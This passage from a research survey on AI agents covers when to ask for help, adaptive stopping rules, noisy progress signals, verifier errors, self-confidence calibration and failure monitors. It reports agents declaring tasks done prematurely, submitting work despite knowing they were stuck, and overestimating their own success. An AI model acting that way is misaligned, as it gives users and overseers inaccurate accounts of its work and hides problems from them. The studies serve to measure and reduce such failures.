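Trinh and colleagues compared how often the agent succeeded when it had all the information and when it had to ask a simulated person for what was missing. The simulated person answered relevant questions. The table again counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask |
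|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is partly due to the scoring, since an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent that noticed each of four gaps with probability 0.8 would find them all only 41% of the time. But the models also missed many gaps, and the two GPT models asked about only 14–27% of the gaps. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, without asking for help.

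Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B with a reward for relevant questions and a penalty for irrelevant or repeated ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other.

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on office tasks with missing information and let the models decide whether to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is late if the missing information is the goal. Gulati and colleagues classify GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but that is doubtful because every task lacked some information, even if some of the gaps were harmless.

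In everyday use, people also intervene on their own initiative. Anthropic found that its coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. These figures don't measure whether the agent asks at the right moments. Experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. They let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, and interrupted it in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

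### What developers tell agents to do

The published guidelines mostly leave the decision to the agent's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, tells an agent to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while limiting real-world side effects. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, a hotel charge exceeds an expense limit that Claude doesn't know, and Claude asks whether to look up the company's policy before it tries again.

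Products also use fixed rules. In auto mode, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed when a classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes an instruction that Claude Code gave when asked about its behaviour. Under that instruction, the agent should proceed with reversible actions that follow from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. This fits the escalation formula. When a mistake is easy to undo, L is small and g/L is large, so the threshold can fall below zero. When a mistake is destructive, L is large and the threshold approaches the helper's accuracy.

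Milco objects that the instruction also says the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, which was untrue in Milco's case. This claim overstates g in the formula, so an agent that believes the claim will escalate too rarely.

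## Do adaptive stopping rules beat a fixed budget in practice?

An adaptive stopping rule responds to what happens during a run, while a fixed budget, such as 50 steps or one hour, does not. A fixed budget takes almost no effort to apply, so an adaptive rule is useful only if it outperforms a well-chosen budget.

### How deployed agents stop

The simplest rule ends a run when the model declares that it has finished or when the run reaches a cap on steps, time or money. For example, in *AGENTSTOP*, Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) allowed agents up to 10 steps to answer a question by searching the web and up to 100 steps to fix a bug, then made them give a final answer.

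Agents sometimes declare success too early. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes projects that span several sessions, where an agent in a later session would see that some features had been built and declare the whole job done. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, the most text it can read at once. Anthropic responded by resetting the context, but cites this as a workaround that can become outdated as models improve.

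A separate check makes it harder for an agent to stop too early. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes such a check in Claude Code. The user sets a completion condition, and after each turn a small, fast model checks whether the conversation so far shows that Claude has met it. If not, the small model gives a reason to guide Claude's next turn. The run ends when the small model judges the condition met or impossible to meet.

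Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends stopping conditions that are easy to verify, such as a number of passed tests, together with a cap on the number of tries. A condition like "all tests pass, or stop after 5 tries" is also met after five failures, so the user has to check whether a run that ends as "achieved" passed the tests or only used up its tries.

Other agents run for too long. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) tested agents in simulated physical environments, where those with no way to exit early often continued to the step limit without completing the task. In the coding test by Pham and colleagues, no run succeeded after step 60, but many failing runs continued, often to the limit of 100. Some agents also repeat the same actions in a loop. Pham and colleagues look for this by measuring how much text two consecutive steps share.

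### What makes a comparison fair

Lowering the cap from 100 steps to 60 would not have reduced the number of those bugs solved, so an adaptive rule that simply stopped at step 60 would seem to save a lot of energy.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks take 2 steps and the other half take 10, and the agent can't tell when it has finished. A fixed budget of 10 steps completes every task. A perfect stopping rule would use 6 steps on average, 40% fewer. Compared with an arbitrary cap of 20 steps, the same rule would appear to save 70%.

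Checking whether to stop also uses compute. If the agent checks after every step and each check takes half as much compute as a step, the average compute per task rises from the equivalent of 6 steps to 9, and the saving over the 10-step budget falls from 40% to 10%. If every task took 6 steps, a fixed 6-step budget would be perfect, and the adaptive rule would only add the compute used by the checks.

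### Stopping when the answer is ready

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared an adaptive rule with a carefully tuned budget and counted the computation used for checking. The study used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A program can interrupt the reasoning, ask for a provisional answer, and let the model continue if that answer doesn't look final. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to work out a person's age. Its provisional answers after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens were 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109. The last was correct, but the model went on to use 1,060 tokens.

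The learned rule prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 points. It estimates whether stopping is safe from features such as the model's confidence and whether its answers have stopped changing. The fixed budget cut off reasoning after the same number of tokens on every question. Both methods had to pass the same test on calibration questions, which showed with 95% confidence that stopping early would lose at most 5% of all questions. A question is lost if the model would answer it correctly with full reasoning but gets it wrong when stopped early.

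Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The table shows how much the savings varied for Qwen3-32B.

| Questions | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Tokens saved, learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 18.3% | 28.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 4.7% | 19.2% |
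| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 33.4% | 19.2% |

On GPQA-Diamond, a few questions need far more reasoning than the rest. For one in ten of the questions that the two Qwen3 models eventually got right, the answer settled only after about 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed budget must be long enough for these questions, while the learned rule can stop earlier on the others. On MMLU-Pro, the corresponding figure was only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, so a short fixed budget was safe. Qwen3-32B also got 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on these questions doesn't lower accuracy, and the fixed budget saved more tokens on them than the learned rule did.

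Simpler adaptive rules did worse. Dong and colleagues tested four, each based on one signal, such as confidence or agreement between consecutive answers. Even when the system could choose among all four, it saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer, so a confidence-based rule needs a strict threshold to stay within the 5% limit and therefore seldom stops early.

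The learned rule's advantage also depends on how much it costs to interrupt the model for each check. On the operator's own hardware, the model can resume from a saved state, but an outside provider may charge for rereading all the earlier reasoning each time. If reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, the learned rule with 14 checks saves nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the fixed budget still saves 23.6%.

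Training a model to reason less can save more tokens than either an adaptive stopping rule or a fixed budget. A 7-billion-parameter model retrained this way used 56% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy, while the best stopping policy on the original model saved 25%. On MMLU-Pro, however, a fixed budget saved more than retraining did.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared ten published stopping methods on five open-weight models and counted the tokens used for checks. No method was consistently best. Stopping early was harder in programming than in mathematics because a provisional program is long, averaging about 600 tokens, and its first lines reveal little. Qwen3.5-9B solved 53% of the programming problems with full reasoning, 36% with no reasoning, and 39% with EntroCut, the most efficient method for that model on mathematics and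 science. Most of the methods ran with their default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

Choosing the best budget for each question in hindsight would have raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on mathematics and science from 82% to 89%, with fewer tokens. This overstates what a real rule could achieve, because the model's answers are partly random and choosing in hindsight selects budgets at which it happened to answer correctly.

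*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested an adaptive rule on a loop in which one agent drafts and revises an answer and another criticises it. The rule stops the loop when the draft's meaning has barely changed for two rounds in a row, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the meaning of consecutive drafts. On 60 questions that required combining facts from several documents, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than a cap of six rounds, with almost the same quality score.

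But the cap of six rounds was arbitrary. Stopping after three rounds used 53% fewer tokens than six, also with almost the same score, and delivering the first draft used 86% fewer. The first draft had the highest average score, 0.70 out of 1 compared with 0.67 after six rounds, although the difference could be due to chance. One round had also matched the adaptive rule on the 20 questions that Shrivastava used for tuning, so an operator who tuned the cap on those questions could have chosen one round.

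A more elaborate version used a language-model judge to score every draft. It stopped after 2.4 rounds on average, but the judge raised token use to 2.3 times that of the full six rounds. The questions had short answers. Revision might be more useful for longer writing, which would make an adaptive rule more useful too.

### Stopping when success is unlikely

A rule can also stop a run that has little chance of success. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from reasoning at length about questions that lack necessary information. They tracked how often the model wrote any of 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine". They compiled the list by comparing how models reason about answerable and unanswerable questions.

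One version of their rule assumes that these phrases appear at a steady average rate when a question is answerable. Suppose the gaps between them average 500 tokens, with a standard deviation of 500. After 2,000 tokens, the model should have written about four phrases, with a standard deviation of two. With eight checks and an overall false alarm limit of 5%, the rule stops the model when the count is about 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number, which here means nine phrases. A second version tracks the density of phrases. Like E-valuator, it sets its threshold from the peaks in past runs, in this case runs on answerable GSM8K problems.

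The baseline was a length limit calibrated on the same GSM8K problems. The table shows how often the second version and the length limit stopped on each kind of question, averaged over 12 models.

| Test set | Unanswerable, phrases | Unanswerable, length | Answerable, phrases | Answerable, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 71% | 32% | 5% | 5% |
| UMWP | 49% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| MiP | 73% | 62% | 3% | 21% |
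| MMLU mathematics | 75% | 40% | 3% | 13% |

The length limit caused many false alarms on MiP and MMLU because answerable questions there need more reasoning than those in GSM8K. The phrases were more reliable on all four sets, and counting them requires no extra model calls. On unanswerable questions, the second version saved 41–70% of tokens. It did worst on UMWP, where many runs ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

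When Nguyen and colleagues applied statistical early stopping to ordinary benchmarks, the results barely differed from those of full reasoning. Questions on those benchmarks normally have answers, so the rule had little to detect. The rule's value to an operator depends on how many unanswerable questions users submit.

Pham and colleagues built AgentStop to stop failing agents that run on a laptop, where wasted work drains the battery. It predicts whether a run will succeed from the lowest probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, the length of each step, and the overlap between consecutive steps. It makes this prediction once, after a chosen step, and stops the run if the predicted chance of success is too low. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut wasted energy by 15–20% or more on web questions and coding, while stopping less than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

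Wasted energy here includes energy used by runs that would have succeeded if AgentStop hadn't stopped them, so stopping too readily can increase waste. On the coding tasks, failed runs used about 90% of all the energy, so the reduction in waste was roughly a sixth of total energy use. AgentStop itself used almost no energy. Each prediction took less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, compared with about 3,000 for a failed coding run.

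AgentStop usually did better than stopping at random or relying on a single probability. Pham and colleagues ignored everything after step 60 in the coding runs, so the savings there don't come from an overly generous cap. They didn't compare AgentStop with caps tuned to balance energy against lost successes. On the harder set of web questions, successful runs usually took two to four steps, so a cap well below 10 steps might have produced part of the saving.

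AgentStop's predictions were only moderately accurate. Given a random successful run and a random failed one, it ranked the successful run higher 60–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it did no better than guessing and saved no more than the simpler methods. That model's token probabilities were similar in successful and failed runs.

In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) studied 11,627 phone calls in which salespeople at a European telecommunications firm offered customers a new electricity contract. Only 5.5% of the calls led to a sale, and failed calls took up 82% of the time. After one minute of a call, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on these calls ranked a successful call above a failed one 94% of the time.

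Manzoor and colleagues trained a stopping rule on past sales calls. In hindsight, the salesperson should have quit each failed call at the first opportunity and stayed on each successful one. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to predict these decisions from the transcript so far. They then used backward induction to set the threshold for quitting at each decision point, valuing time by the sales that new calls would bring in.

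They tested the rule on 2,438 recorded calls, which had lasted 128 hours and led to 132 sales.

| Rule | Hours saved | Original sales kept | Expected sales including new calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople's own decisions | 0 | 132 | 132 |
| May quit after 60 or 90 seconds | 46 | 128 | 175 |
| May quit after 30, 60 or 90 seconds | 69 | 110 | 181 |

The last column assumes that salespeople use the saved time for new calls that are as productive as the old ones. Allowing the rule to quit after 30 seconds saves another 23 hours but loses 18 more sales, so this is worthwhile only if the firm has plenty of other customers to call. Similarly, an agent's saved compute is useful only if there is something better to use it for, such as another task or a stronger model.

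Manzoor and colleagues also tried a fixed deadline for every call, but expected sales were lower at any deadline than with the salespeople's own decisions. Successful calls lasted 630 seconds on average and failed ones 169, so a deadline ends many successful calls but few failed ones. The sales figures don't include the $150 cost of training and running the language model.

### When an adaptive rule is worth using

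The studies differ in how demanding their comparisons were.

| Study | Compared with | Cost of stopping rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Tuned token budget | Counted | Saved 22.7% of tokens, against 20.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Full reasoning, best budget in hindsight | Counted | No method consistently best |
| Shrivastava | Arbitrary cap of six rounds | Counted | Saved 38% of tokens, but a cap of one round saved 86% |
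| Xie and colleagues | Calibrated length limit | Not measured, but small | Stopped 49–75% of unanswerable questions, against 9–62% |
| Pham and colleagues | Step caps, random stopping, single signals | Counted | Wasted 15–20% less energy |
| Manzoor and colleagues | Salespeople, every possible deadline | Reported separately | 33–37% more expected sales |

Adaptive rules help most when tasks vary in difficulty. When they don't, one well-chosen budget suits nearly all of them, as with the short answers that needed only one draft. The benefit also depends on whether failed or successful runs last longer. A fixed cap already removes much of the waste when failed runs are longer, but when successful runs are longer, as in the sales calls, it stops runs that would have succeeded.

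The signal must also become informative before the agent has used most of its budget. In Pham and colleagues' coding runs, the first ten steps used nearly 60% of the energy, so even a perfect prediction at that point could have saved only about 40%. In the sales calls, a perfect decision after one minute would have saved 64% of the time spent on failed calls.

A rule that works on one kind of task may fail on another. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a policy on one benchmark and used it on a different one, it exceeded the 5% limit on lost questions in 18 of 44 cases. This was true of both the fixed budget and the learned rule. For example, policies calibrated on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B lost about 22% of the questions on MATH-500, which need longer reasoning. The sales rule also did less well in a campaign six months later, raising expected sales by 10–16%.

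Recalibrating on the new task brought the losses back below 5% in every case. Recalibrating takes at least 59 questions with known answers, because a policy with a true loss rate of 5% would have a 4.8% chance (0.95 to the 59th power) of losing none of them. An operator can use the same questions to choose between a fixed budget and a learned rule. Dong and colleagues made this choice for each combination of model and benchmark and saved 23.7% of tokens on average, slightly more than either method saved when used throughout.

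## What happens when progress signals are noisy or miscalibrated?

A progress signal is anything an agent uses to judge how a run is going, such as a test result, a score or its own confidence. Most of the guarantees so far assume that the agent knows how reliable these signals are. Errors in the signals can do harm even if nobody exploits them. Some errors only delay the agent's decision, while others make the agent wrong far more often than it expects.

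### Noise at a known rate

In the pass/fail test, a check passes with probability 0.8 if the run is on track and 0.5 if it is off track. Suppose the program that records the results gets 10% of them wrong at random. An on-track run now shows a pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and an off-track run still shows a pass 50% of the time. An agent that knows the error rate uses a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.5 = 1.48 for a pass and 0.26/0.5 = 0.52 for a fail, instead of 1.6 and 0.4.

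Each check now carries less information. In an on-track run, the sum of log-likelihood ratios rises by 0.120 per check on average, down from 0.193. If we ignore overshoot, the test takes about 22 checks instead of 14 for an on-track run and 20 instead of 12 for an off-track one. The error rates stay at 5%.

Shaikh measures the information per observation by the Chernoff information, C. If an agent decides after a fixed number of observations t, its chance of error is at most a constant times e^(−Ct). Here C drops from 0.053 to 0.032, so the agent needs about 1.7 times as many observations for the same confidence. An operator can use C to compare possible signals before designing a stopping rule.

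The agent needs the noise rate, though. If it kept using the old ratios, it would stop about 17% of on-track runs instead of 5%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the agent runs every check twice and treats the two results as independent, although the second always matches the first. Its sum then moves twice as far as it should. When the agent thinks the evidence favours one hypothesis by 19 to 1, the true ratio is only the square root of 19, or about 4.4. Ignoring overshoot, the error rate is 1/(1 + 4.4) = 19% instead of 5%. Counting each check three times would raise it to 27%.

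Partial correlation has a milder effect. Shaikh simulated an agent that treated signals as independent when each one had a correlation of 0.6 with the one before. In a long series, such signals carry only a quarter as much information as independent ones, but accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 95.8% for independent signals. The simulated signals were very informative, and Shaikh chose the best escalation threshold separately for each case, which partly corrects for overconfident beliefs. An agent that calculated its boundaries by assuming independence would not have that correction.

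### Runs that go wrong halfway

Wald's test also assumes that a run is either on track or off track from start to finish. A run that goes well for 50 checks and then breaks fits neither hypothesis. An agent could score the evidence that something is wrong by adding 2 points for a fail and subtracting 1 for a pass, since a fail is about as strong as two passes. While the run is on track, the score falls by an average of 0.4 per check, to about −20 after 50 checks. Once the run breaks, the score rises by an average of only 0.5 per check. If the alarm is set at 10 points, the agent needs about 60 more checks to reach it, and about 40 of those only cancel out the earlier good results.

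The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule, which never lets the score fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is the number of points for the latest check. Good results can no longer build up credit. If the alarm is set at 10 points, the agent detects the break after about 18 checks on average, even if the score was at zero when the run broke.

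However, false alarms are certain to happen eventually. An on-track run triggers one every 660 checks on average, so roughly one run in seven would have a false alarm within 100 checks. Lowering the alarm threshold to 8 points cuts the delay to 14 checks but causes a false alarm every 250 checks on average. An operator therefore chooses an average time between false alarms rather than an error rate for the whole run.

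*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of monitoring for deployed models, where the prompts, the tools or the model itself may change. It suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on the earlier ones. For example, several failed tests in a row may be normal while an agent is restructuring a program, but a rule that assumes the checks are independent would treat them as a breakdown.

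Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied CUSUM to live agents. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict features of the next step, including its text, tool use and token probabilities, and adds up its prediction errors. Dubey compared it with a simpler monitor that scored each step separately. When at least nine steps remained after a failure began, CUSUM's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher. With three steps or fewer, it was only 9 points higher. Many failures leave too little time for detection. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor caught only 5% of the failures.

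The monitor also depended heavily on calibration. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time, up from 53%. It detected fairly reliably when an agent was stuck in a loop, but seldom when a tool had returned the wrong document.

Where a direct check was possible, it did better than the monitor. A program that recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy runs.

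### When wrong answers pass

Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts at a task are right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones. If the agent delivers the first accepted answer, that answer is right 69% of the time, however many tries the agent may make. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of delivering a right answer within N tries:

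(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

Here a is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. In the example they are 0.10 and 0.145, so the agent succeeds 10% of the time with one try, 37% with five and 66% with twenty, but never more than 69% however many tries it gets. Rejecting correct answers also lowers this ceiling, which would be 53% if the verifier rejected half of them.

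Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy on short programming problems. They used a benchmark's original tests to select solutions and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether those solutions were correct. Even with unlimited tries, several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

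They also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if the attempts themselves are not penalized. This is because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 30% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 1% right. A right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1. With the same verifier, another attempt gains an average of 0.265 points on an easy task and loses 0.04 on a hard one. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. After six rejections, the odds that it is easy have fallen from even to 1 to 8, and the agent should give up, because the next answer to pass would probably be wrong.

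The rate of false passes depends on the model as well as the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted answers are more often wrong when they come from a weaker model. Iyengar found that a larger share of wrong answers pass when the model is stronger, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings can both be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to spot. An operator who switches models should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again.

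Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judgements rather than one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra judgements raise the highest achievable success rate on a problem only if they increase the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones, and on most of these problems they did not. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine judgements raised the success rate by 1 to 5 percentage points.

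Using a verifier can even lower an agent's success rate. When a software agent had only one attempt, discarding the patches that a verifier rejected cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of those patches were right and the agent had no replacement. Iyengar therefore recommends running a small pilot on tasks with known answers to decide how many attempts to make and how strictly to check them. On new tasks, plans based on such pilots came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, if the operator used a suitable model of the verifier's errors. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

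Choosing among finished attempts is also hard. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times. A random attempt succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have chosen a successful one on 85% of the tasks. Qwen itself chose a successful attempt on 54% of the tasks, and GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, did so on 65%.

### What a wrong belief costs

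Shaikh proved a limit on how much an incorrect belief can cost an agent that uses the threshold from the escalation formula:

excess cost ≤ L × average |estimated belief − true belief|

L is the loss from a wrong answer, and the true belief is the probability that an ideal observer would calculate from the same signals. An error in the agent's estimate matters only when the estimate and the true belief fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Escalating and finishing alone have the same expected loss at the threshold, so choosing wrongly adds an expected loss of L times the distance from the true belief to the threshold. This is at most L times the distance from the true belief to the estimate, because the threshold lies between them.

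For example, suppose L is 1 and the threshold is 0.75, as in the last step of Shaikh's simulation. An agent whose true belief is 0.70 but whose estimate is 0.80 submits its own answer, with an expected loss of 0.30, when escalating would have reduced the loss to 0.25. The difference of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.10.

The limit doesn't hold for an arbitrary threshold. If the agent used 0.5 in the same situation, a true belief of 0.49 and an estimate of 0.51 would increase its loss by 0.26, although the estimate is off by only 0.02. For such thresholds, Shaikh's bound has a second term, the difference in loss between the two actions at the threshold multiplied by the probability that the true and estimated beliefs lead to different actions. Like the escalation formula, the result covers only a single choice between escalating now and finishing alone.

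Nobody can observe the true belief, but an operator can measure the agent's Brier score, the average squared difference between the agent's belief and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The excess loss is at most L times the square root of the amount by which the agent's Brier score exceeds the ideal observer's. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated but can't use that belief to choose which tasks to hand over.

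In Shaikh's simulation, failures that looked like successes did the most damage. When 30% of the failing cases produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent escalated 37% of tasks instead of 47%. The misleading cases made up 12% of all tasks, and the helper would have solved nine tenths of them, so missing them all would have lowered accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. The actual drop was 9.5 points. No threshold could catch these cases without also escalating successes that looked the same.

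Ordinary estimation error did little harm by comparison. An agent that learned its likelihood ratios from 25 labelled runs had costs about 1% higher than an agent that knew them exactly.

### How well agents predict their own success

Real agents overestimate their chance of success on average, and their estimates often fail to separate successes from failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success from either the unfinished run or the final patch.

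| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of run | At 50% | At 75% | From final patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the runs, but by about the same amount in successful and failed runs. A rule that stopped Claude when its estimate dropped below 30% would have stopped many successful runs along with the failures. The final estimates were hardly more useful, ranking a successful patch above a failed one only 51–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

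Asking the second copy to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT, the prompt only lowered the estimates uniformly, which an operator could do more easily by rescaling them to match past results. Rescaling reduced GPT's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt reduced it to 0.30. But rescaling doesn't change how the estimates rank the patches, so GPT's estimates would still barely distinguish good patches from bad. For Claude, looking for bugs seemed to improve the ranking too, from 55% to 64%, although with 100 tasks this could be chance.

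Confidence doesn't always fall during a run. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every tool call on about 500 programming tasks. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. These agents judged their own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate copy of the agent, which may explain part of the difference in results.

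Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and charged $1 for a failed one. The models could solve half of the tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given their stated beliefs about their chances of success, but they overestimated those chances and so accepted too many contracts. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, became more selective after seeing their own failures. This supports Shaikh's view that more accurate beliefs matter more than a better decision rule, at least when the costs are this simple.

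Newer models are still overconfident. Suvarna and colleagues asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, while Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41.

Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence c at every step of a simulated household task. The reward included the term

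1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. On average, this term is highest when c equals the true chance of success, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. Training reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

Most of the gain came from recognising difficult tasks. The trained agent's confidence predicted from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to escalate a task than for deciding whether to restart a run. Confidence can also look informative only because it tracks how long a run has lasted. In a related experiment on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output beat the trained confidence in two of three environments.

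### Searching with noisy scores

In the secretary problem, even a little noise can make it hard to find the best option. Krieger and Samuel-Cahn (2012), in *The Noisy Secretary Problem and Some Results on Extreme Concomitant Variables*, studied a searcher who sees each applicant's quality with random error. With normally distributed qualities and errors, a correlation of 0.9 between observed and true quality, and 10,000 applicants, the classic rule finds the best applicant 13.8% of the time, compared with 36.8% without noise. Stopping earlier helps slightly, since the best cutoff, 2,740 applicants instead of 3,678, raises the success rate to 14.1%.

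More applicants make the problem worse, because the top candidates get closer together while the errors stay the same size. The applicant who looks best is actually the best 65% of the time with ten applicants and 30% of the time with 10,000. With normal distributions, this chance approaches zero as the number of applicants grows.

The loss is much smaller if the goal is a good option rather than the very best one. At a correlation of 0.9, the option that looks best is on average 90% as far above the mean as the truly best one. An agent choosing among drafts can therefore tolerate moderate noise, but should expect the winner to be worse than its score suggests. *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* (2026) accounts for this by stopping when even the low end of an option's plausible range is good enough. When all options come from the same unknown distribution, this method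 can get about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what someone who saw every value in advance would get.

A single large error can do more damage than constant small ones. Bradac, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* that one false high value near the start defeats the classic rule, because no later option can beat it and the search runs to the end. An agent that keeps its drafts will instead stop too early if a faulty test gives a draft a perfect score, and deliver it.

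Bradac and colleagues designed rules for sequences that mix genuine options, which arrive at random times, with false ones, whose values and arrival times are arbitrary. No rule can reliably find the best genuine option in this setting. However, they showed that a randomised rule can pick something at least as good as the second-best genuine option, with a probability that shrinks only slowly as the number of options grows, no matter how many are false.

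Extra information can make a rule more fragile. *The Secretary Problem with Predicted Additive Gap* (2024) shows that a searcher who knows the gap between the best value and some other value can beat the usual 1/e guarantee. But if the stated gap is even slightly too large, the threshold can exceed every option, and the searcher selects nothing. A modified rule tolerates such errors and keeps an advantage when the prediction is accurate.

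Bandit rules that drop weak options have a similar problem. According to *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), a small amount of corruption can make standard methods eliminate the best option.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) measures corruption by its total size C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's reward. Corruption can then shift an option's average over n results by at most C/n. If C is 5 and results range from 0 to 1, that is at most 0.5 after ten tests and 0.05 after a hundred. An agent that knows C can add C/n to its margin of error before dropping an option, which delays early eliminations but has little effect later. The 2019 method tolerates corruption even when C is unknown. Both methods allow for an adversary who chooses which results to falsify, but their guarantees are useful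 only if the total corruption is small compared with the number of tests.

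## What happens when an agent can influence its own progress signal?

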